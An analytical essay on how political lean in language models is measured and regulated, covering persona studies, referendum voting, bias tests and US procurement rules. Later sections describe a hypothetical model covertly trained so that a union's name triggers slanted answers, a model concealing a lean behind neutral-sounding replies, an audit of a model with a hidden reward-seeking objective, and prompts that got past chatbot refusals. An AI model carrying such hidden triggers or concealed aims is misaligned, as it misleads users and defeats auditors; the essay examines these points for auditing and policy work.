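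These reports may not reveal why the models answer as they do. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves treat the reports as behaviour and warn that a model's account of itself can differ from the computation behind its answers. A model that already favours an option may name it as the one the asker wants, much as people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The models also rated the imagined asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle, which fits poorly with the idea that they were trying to please a left-wing academic.

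A further test counts more directly against the idea that the default lean depends on an imagined academic asker. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey in the post. If the idea were right, introducing the asker as a retiree should have removed much of the lean. But the average distance from Democrats rose by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican.

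The models may infer that retirees want left-wing answers too. If so, "gives people the answers it infers they want, which are left-wing unless they say they are conservative" predicts the same results as "leans left, unless the asker says he is conservative". Interpretivists would see little reason to choose between these descriptions. Trait realists would see a reason, because only the second suggests that the model has its own position, but they would need evidence from inside the model to support that description.

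### From opinions to votes

A label based on a model's opinions might also fail to predict how it votes on a particular law. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national laws several times a year. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches voters to candidates by their views, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026.

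Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost every referendum question in the main test, which left eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.20, Mistral Large 2512, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Command A. On Smartvote, they agreed most with the left and less with each party further to the right. The rank correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77. On the referendums, the correlation averaged 0.34 and was not significant for any single model. Most models agreed most with the Centre party on the referendums, and agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on Smartvote.

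Barmettler also tested whether the models furthest left on Smartvote voted furthest left in the referendums. He found no significant relationship (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). But with eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant, so he could have detected only a very strong one. The models also had similar Smartvote positions, which made any relationship harder to detect. His study gives little reason to believe that the questionnaire predicts which models will vote further left, but it doesn't rule that out.

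The change in the average position is better evidence, since it appeared in all eight models. Barmettler favours the explanation that models give progressive answers about principles but more cautious ones about a specific law with costs. This doesn't fit his materials very well. One Smartvote question is about a quite specific policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum prompts contained only a short official summary.

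The yes-or-no format may have mattered more. Smartvote allows "rather yes" and "rather no", whereas a referendum forces a choice between change and the status quo. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones. Someone could therefore predict 45 of Grok's 48 votes correctly by assuming it always votes no, without labelling it left-wing or centrist.

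Some models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler argues that memorization can't explain the move to the centre, but it could explain part of the move. If the centre parties were usually on the winning side, a model that repeated the results would agree with them. He found no significant drop in agreement with the public on votes held after a model's release, but Llama and Command A, for example, had only eight such votes each. Barmettler worked alone, and other researchers need to replicate his result with more models.

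Models can still lean left when they vote on real parliamentary motions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the radical right.

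Chen and colleagues removed the persuasive preambles and kept only each motion's call for action, so the models judged specific proposals. The models also had to vote for or against, except in Spain, where they could abstain. Forcing a choice on specific proposals is therefore not enough to make every model a centrist. The results might conflict because the models in the Swiss study were much newer and larger, or because referendums differ from parliamentary motions.

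The votes still don't support a simple left-wing label. On a standard map of European parties, where lower scores are more liberal, the models' votes made them moderate on social questions in the Netherlands, at about 5 to 6. Progressive Dutch parties such as GreenLeft–Labour scored 1 to 2. A tendency to vote yes could also affect how often a model agrees with each party, because a model that supported everything would agree most with the parties that supported the most motions.

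In another test, the researchers kept each motion the same but changed the party that had supposedly proposed it. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini was less likely to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party. This matched the lean in its votes, as someone who called the model left-wing would expect. Llama 2 7B, by contrast, became more supportive when the prompt named almost any party. Chen and colleagues didn't give the models a questionnaire, so their results don't show whether a questionnaire score could have predicted the lean in votes.

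### How much depends on the model

Two teams seem to disagree about whether an ideology label should describe the model. Sakhawat and colleagues, who gave 26 models three questionnaires, attributed over 90 per cent of the variation in scores to the model and under 2 per cent to the phrasing of the questions. Bućan and colleagues attributed less than 3 per cent to the model and about 90 per cent to its instructions.

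Bućan and colleagues explain that Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and changed the wording, while their own study kept the wording fixed and gave the models 12 personas, from moderate to extreme. An imaginary example shows how both results can be correct. In it, negative scores are left-wing, and Model A always scores two points to the left of Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
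| First wording | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Second wording | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Left-wing persona | −9 | −7 |
| Right-wing persona | +3 | +5 |

A researcher who collects only the top two rows will attribute 96 per cent of the variation to the model, while one who collects only the bottom two will attribute 3 per cent to it. The difference between the models is the same in both cases, but in the second it is much smaller than the effect of the personas.

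A high percentage in either study therefore doesn't mean that a label will predict a model's behavior well in general. The model's usual lean helps predict its answers when a company runs it without a political persona, but if the company tells it to be a hardline conservative, that instruction is a far better guide. In May 2026 Bućan and colleagues tested seven models (GPT-5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Qwen3.6 Max Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), and none kept its usual position under every persona.

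They argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because the most extreme left-wing persona moved five of the seven models less far left on economics than a milder one did. A model that simply gave people what they asked for should have moved further left. The result suggests a limit on what the models will say, but it is weak evidence about how they treat users, because the models were given personas to adopt rather than information about who was asking.

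Tests with personas also provide some support for broad labels. Bućan and colleagues found that few answers combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, even in a further test where the instructions asked for such combinations. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, seven of the eight models, when given an authoritarian left-wing persona, gave left-wing economic answers 74 per cent of the time on average but authoritarian social answers only 48 per cent of the time. Models seem to have learned which opinions usually go together, and seem to have difficulty separating some of them. Converse called this constraint, and it is why one label can help predict a model's answers on several topics.

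### Work other than giving opinions

People may also expect a left-leaning model's politics to affect how it does tasks that don't ask for an opinion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* had its eight models decide whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against ten groups. It measured success by how often a model gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one. Random scoring would do this 50 per cent of the time.

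Every model was worst at recognising abuse of either women or Black people, and best at recognising abuse of either LGBTQ+ people or Christians. Someone who knew only that most of the models leaned left might wrongly have expected them to be best at recognising abuse of women and Black people. These results don't show a bias against any group, because some groups' texts may have been harder to classify.

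Political personas moved Political Compass scores by several points but changed the models' estimates of hatefulness only modestly. In another task, the models judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative attitude towards something. Left-wing personas lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points and right-wing personas by about 11, so the choice of side made little difference. The study didn't test whether a model's usual Political Compass score predicted its performance, which is what someone relying on the label would most need to know.

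### How much a label saves

Observers can put a number on what a label tells them by using Dennett's test, that a real pattern allows a shorter description than a full list. Suppose every question has one left-wing and one right-wing answer. Listing a model's answers takes one bit per question. If the observer knows that a proportion p of the answers are left-wing, an efficient code needs on average only

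H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per question. This quantity is called entropy. It is 1 when p is one half, because the observer can then do no better than guess, and 0 when all the answers are the same. The label saves 1 − H(p) bits per question.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the left-wing answer 75 per cent of the time. H(0.75) is about 0.81, so the label "left-leaning" reduces uncertainty about each answer by about 0.19 bits. Now suppose that half of the askers are conservatives, and that the model gives them the left-wing answer only 30 per cent of the time but still gives it to the other half 75 per cent of the time. The left-wing share across all askers is then 52.5 per cent, and the label reduces uncertainty by about 0.002 bits.

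An observer who knows who is asking predicts the answers much better. He expects the left-wing answer 75 per cent of the time in one group of conversations and 30 per cent in the other. The average of the entropies H(0.75) and H(0.30) is about 0.85 bits, so his description saves about 0.15 bits.

| Share of askers who are conservative | Left-wing answers overall | Saved by the label alone | Saved by the label and the asker |
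|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 10% | 70.5% | 0.12 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.002 bits | 0.15 bits |

The plain label is therefore still useful when few askers are conservative. But these figures depend on the observer knowing the overall share of left-wing answers. If half of the askers are conservative and he keeps expecting left-wing answers 75 per cent of the time, he will need about 1.17 bits per question, more than the 1 bit he would need if he ignored the label and treated both answers as equally likely.

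Adding the asker to the description also means telling the observer which group each asker belongs to. With two equal groups, that takes one bit per asker, which is more than the description saves on a single question. If each person asks 20 questions, it takes only 0.05 bits per question, and the longer description is worth using. A user who wants to know what the model will tell him doesn't need this extra information, since he already knows his own politics.

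Törnberg and Schimmel's percentages resemble the ones in this example, but the formula doesn't apply to them because they measure closeness to each party rather than a choice between two answers. The percentages in *Navigating the digital spectrum* are better suited to it. The 71 per cent for the largest Gemma model's economic answers corresponds to a saving of about 0.13 bits per question. The saving is about 0.01 bits for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose answers pointed left 56 per cent of the time.

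### What a better description would contain

"Left-leaning" is a reasonable guide to how most of the larger models tested answer multiple-choice questions about politics when the prompt contains no information about the asker. The label remains accurate across many changes of wording and most changes of language, though not for every model. In Barmettler's test, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of the proposals, while Mistral did so on half. Mistral voted yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions.

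The label does not predict well what a model will say to someone who says he is a conservative, or how it will behave when given a political persona. It is unclear how well the label predicts votes on real laws, because the Swiss results conflict with those from the other three countries.

A better description would include the model version, the date, the kind of task, the language, the asker, and how often the description proved right. For example, "On partisan US survey questions in April 2026, GPT-5 answered more like Democrats at least 70 per cent of the time when it had no information about the asker, and more like Republicans about 85 per cent of the time when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican." This is longer than "left-leaning", but a Republican could use it to predict how the model will answer them.

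Sometimes a description that doesn't mention politics works better than an ideology label, as with Grok's referendum votes. When Bućan and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 Max Preview no persona, it chose "neutral" for 82 per cent of the statements, so "usually doesn't take a side" would be a better summary of its answers.

None of these studies labeled models from a questionnaire and then tested how well the labels predicted the same models' answers to new questions, essays and votes when different kinds of people were asking. Researchers could run this test by choosing each model's label from half of the questions and publishing the label's predictions before collecting any other data. If the label still saved a worthwhile number of bits on the essays and votes, it would describe more than how the model fills in questionnaires.

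## What government rules and company tests count as ideological bias

Federal agencies and AI companies already decide whether models are politically biased. They define bias differently, so a model can satisfy one rule or test and fail another.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, is the best-known rule. It allows US federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Neutral models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user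 prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The ban on encoding judgments depends on what the developer intended. A developer would break it by secretly training a model to praise one party, but not if the model praised that party just as often because of an accident in its training text, even though users would read the same answers. An agency might still object to the accidental lean under the wording about manipulation, if it thinks software can manipulate people without its developer intending it.

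Trump's executive order doesn't define ideology in general. It describes DEI with a list that includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. On a strict reading, a model could violate the order by using one of these concepts in an otherwise balanced answer. The order doesn't name any right-wing dogma, though its ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides.

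In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. He repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that want more can ask about training, system prompts and filters, and request the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

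Vought's memo sets no pass mark and names no independent evaluator. Hickok (2026) criticises it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The user reports reflect perceived slant, because agency staff will complain about answers that seem biased to them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on putting the principles into its contracts. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates and told them that compliance was mandatory. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise, but the order has no end date.

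### A change of wording

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts for much of the federal government, has moved away from the order's wording. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a draft from June 2026 that would have required contractors to "ensure" that models followed the principles. The draft listed several ways slant could enter a model's answers, including the choice of training data, later fine-tuning, reference documents and system prompts.

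GSA dropped most of this in the version it issued in September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But GSA may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and the government may suspend use of a model at any time. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect for new solicitations on 19 October 2026.

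The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" would cover a lean that a model learned by accident, because it doesn't depend on the developer's intentions. It would not cover a partisan speech that a user had asked for. What makes content ideological is less clear. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that the phrase could mean very different things to different people, and she worries that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike.

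The change doesn't release agencies from the executive order. FedScoop notes that contractors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA has removed the list of principles from the clause.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

Companies have had to be more specific because they can't automate a test without telling the grader what to look for. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five kinds of bias: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, amplifying a user's charged language, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing a political question without good reason.

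OpenAI tested its models on about 500 prompts, with five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than its earlier ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI had written to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative prompts did.

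Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether models treat opposing views with equal depth and engagement. Six models received 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly in US politics. The prompts in each pair made the same kind of request from opposite sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the replies. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other would score badly.

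In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. Anthropic measured refusals and the acknowledgement of opposing views separately. Llama acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Sonnet did (in 31 per cent of replies, compared with 35), so a model can often mention opposing views and still give one side more help.

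Using an Anthropic model to grade Anthropic's models invites suspicion, but GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on even-handedness for 92 per cent of a sample of the pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. The two models therefore applied the instructions in much the same way, though the public might not agree with their verdicts. Hall and his colleagues found that AI ratings of slant often differed from the public's.

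Newer Claude models have reportedly done better. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run website, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99 per cent for even-handedness. The site could not find how many prompt pairs were used or who or what graded them. In its own test of Sonnet and Haiku, a grader from outside Anthropic judged the replies even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with failure on about 8 per cent of all such pairs, so this test cannot confirm or refute the 99 per cent score.

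Both companies treat bias as a pattern in answers, but neither test produces an ideology label. Suppose one model always gives Democrats more help, while another favours Democrats on half of the topics and Republicans on the rest. Both would fail every pair in Anthropic's test, although only the first leans left. OpenAI's score doesn't show which way a model leans either, since a model that volunteers its opinions loses points whichever side it takes.

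A model can also lean left and still score well on Anthropic's test. The test has nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and direct requests for an opinion. Judging by the totals, each type probably has one pair of prompts per topic. If so, a model that took the left's side whenever someone asked its opinion, but helped both sides equally in the other eight types, would still score about 89 per cent. This may help explain how Grok 4 scored 96 per cent in the same year that readers rated Grok the furthest left of five models.

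### Three chatbots with disputed politics

The choice between these standards matters most when they give different verdicts. Consider three imaginary chatbots.

A developer secretly trains a model to oppose a particular farmworkers' union. The model gives balanced answers on every national issue, but the union's name acts as a trigger. When a prompt includes it, the model dwells on the union's old scandals and leaves out the best arguments for joining.

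A right-wing broadcaster rents an ordinary, even-handed model and offers it to the public under the broadcaster's own name, without changing anything else.

A newspaper gives a neutral model the hidden list of left-wing positions from the earlier example, and no reader notices the lean.

| Chatbot | Readers who know the brand | Tests of its answers | The order's ban on encoding judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
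| Trained against the union | neutral | neutral, unless a prompt mentions the union | broken |
| Carries the broadcaster's name | right-wing | neutral | not broken |
| Follows the newspaper's list | neutral | biased with the list, neutral without it | unclear |

Judged by ordinary users' impressions, the broadcaster's chatbot is biased and the one that opposes the union is not. Under the executive order, the results are reversed, because only the second chatbot's developer deliberately hid a judgment in it. A defender of the response-dependent view can avoid the mistake about the broadcaster's chatbot by counting only the impressions of readers who don't know its brand.

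The newspaper's chatbot is harder to classify because the order forbids "developers" to encode judgments, and the model's developer encoded none. Vought's guidance suggests that resellers disclose any instructions, filters or training they have added, so an agency buying such a chatbot from a reseller could ask about the system prompt. But agencies need to ask for this only if they want more than the minimum information. The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see might even permit the list if the reseller showed it to them.

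Developers already let their customers write such instructions. Anthropic says businesses that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. Anthropic also found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. In its comparison, Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so some of the differences in scores may come from the prompts rather than the models.

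Researchers can't always tell what instructions a model has received. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US election races. It used the interface that developers use to build products, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 per cent. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* adds that every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (words or fragments of words) that the researchers couldn't see or remove.

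Those hidden tokens may not explain Grok's choices. When Parikh turned off web search for 30 races, Grok named no candidate in 27 of them and a Democrat in the other three. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the Democrat in 24. Parikh suggested that GPT's preference came from the model itself, while Grok's depended largely on what it searched for and which sources it found. The sample is small, but the difference is large. OpenAI's bias test left out web search, so it could miss bias that comes from search.

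### When to look inside the model

Researchers can find out why people disagree about the broadcaster's or the newspaper's chatbot without looking inside it. They can hide the broadcaster's name from readers and see whether the impression of bias disappears. They can delete the newspaper's list and ask the same questions again. Outside tests could miss the third chatbot's opposition to the union, because an outsider who doesn't know about the union has no reason to mention it.

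A larger test would help only a little. If people asked the model about 1,000 political topics and the developer had slanted its answers on one, a test of 150 topics chosen at random would miss that one 85 per cent of the time. Even if a test like Anthropic's, with nine pairs per topic, included the slanted topic and the model failed all nine, the model's score would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic regards the three-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet as very small, so nobody would notice a 0.7-point drop. Companies also tend to choose famous controversies, which makes them even less likely to test a local union.

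Training a model to sound neutral makes it harder to tell whether it has a political lean. One trait Anthropic has rewarded in Claude is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A model could do this by having no lean or by concealing one, and readers would see the same balanced answers either way.

The slanted training has changed the model's weights, though, whether or not anyone mentions the union. Researchers with access to the weights can look for the change before users encounter it. A probe for left-right ideology might miss it, since the relevant activations may appear only when the union's name appears. Records of the model's training data could be more useful.

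Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted would get high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs had flaws. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send the model prompts did not.

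The exercise gives some reason to think that auditors with more access have a better chance of finding a concealed political slant. But the planted objective wasn't political, and one failure is little evidence about what prompts alone can reveal. The successful teams had both the training data and the weights, so their success doesn't show that examining the network would have been enough.

US policy discourages agencies from seeking model weights, the most revealing kind of access. Trump told the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose them, and Vought passed that advice on to agencies. The policy makes commercial sense because a competitor who obtained the weights could copy the model. Agencies can still ask how the developer trained the model, but a developer who had deliberately slanted it would have a strong reason not to say so.

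### Whether only the output matters

A purchaser might reply that only a model's output matters, because that is all people encounter. On this view, a slant that never appears in an answer affects nobody, so an agency that finds the broadcaster's chatbot even-handed can ignore its name. Nor does it help staff who read the newspaper chatbot's left-wing answers that the underlying model is neutral.

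The reply is right about all the output a model will ever produce, but tests cover only a sample. OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed any sign of political bias. If one question in 20,000 concerned the farmworkers' union, the model could give a slanted answer to every one of them and still be within OpenAI's estimate, because those answers would make up only 0.005 per cent of responses.

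The low figure also depends on how rarely people ask ChatGPT about politics. If political questions made up 1 per cent of its traffic, bias in 0.01 per cent of all responses could mean bias in 1 per cent of the political ones. That would still be a good result, but a voter would care more about the rate among political responses.

The election study shows that results can depend heavily on whether researchers test a model through its consumer app or its developer interface. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined to recommend candidates, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the press that the study didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That is a fair defence of the app, but according to IBTimes UK, Parikh found that simple prompts could get round the refusals, and the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results. A voting guide built on the developer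 interface might not have the app's safeguards at all.

Anthropic lists other omissions in its test. The test graded single replies to short prompts, so it couldn't detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation. It also didn't assess politics outside the United States. OpenAI began with US English too, but it says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere.

A defender of output testing can answer that testers should sample more and keep sampling after the model is in use. This would catch many ordinary leans. Vought's requirement that agencies let staff report biased outputs serves the same purpose, but it relies on staff noticing the bias, and only about half of the people Fisher and colleagues gave a biased chatbot noticed it. Someone who had never heard the best arguments for a union would find it especially hard to notice that an answer left them out.

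Output tests are also a poor guide to how a model will behave after someone modifies it. Vought's rules apply to purchased models even if the agency modifies them further. Suppose an agency bought the model trained on left-wing pamphlets, which would pass every test as neutral because it declines political questions. If the agency then trained it to be more forthcoming, the left-wing answers might return, so an agency planning such changes has good reason to ask what the model was trained on before buying it.
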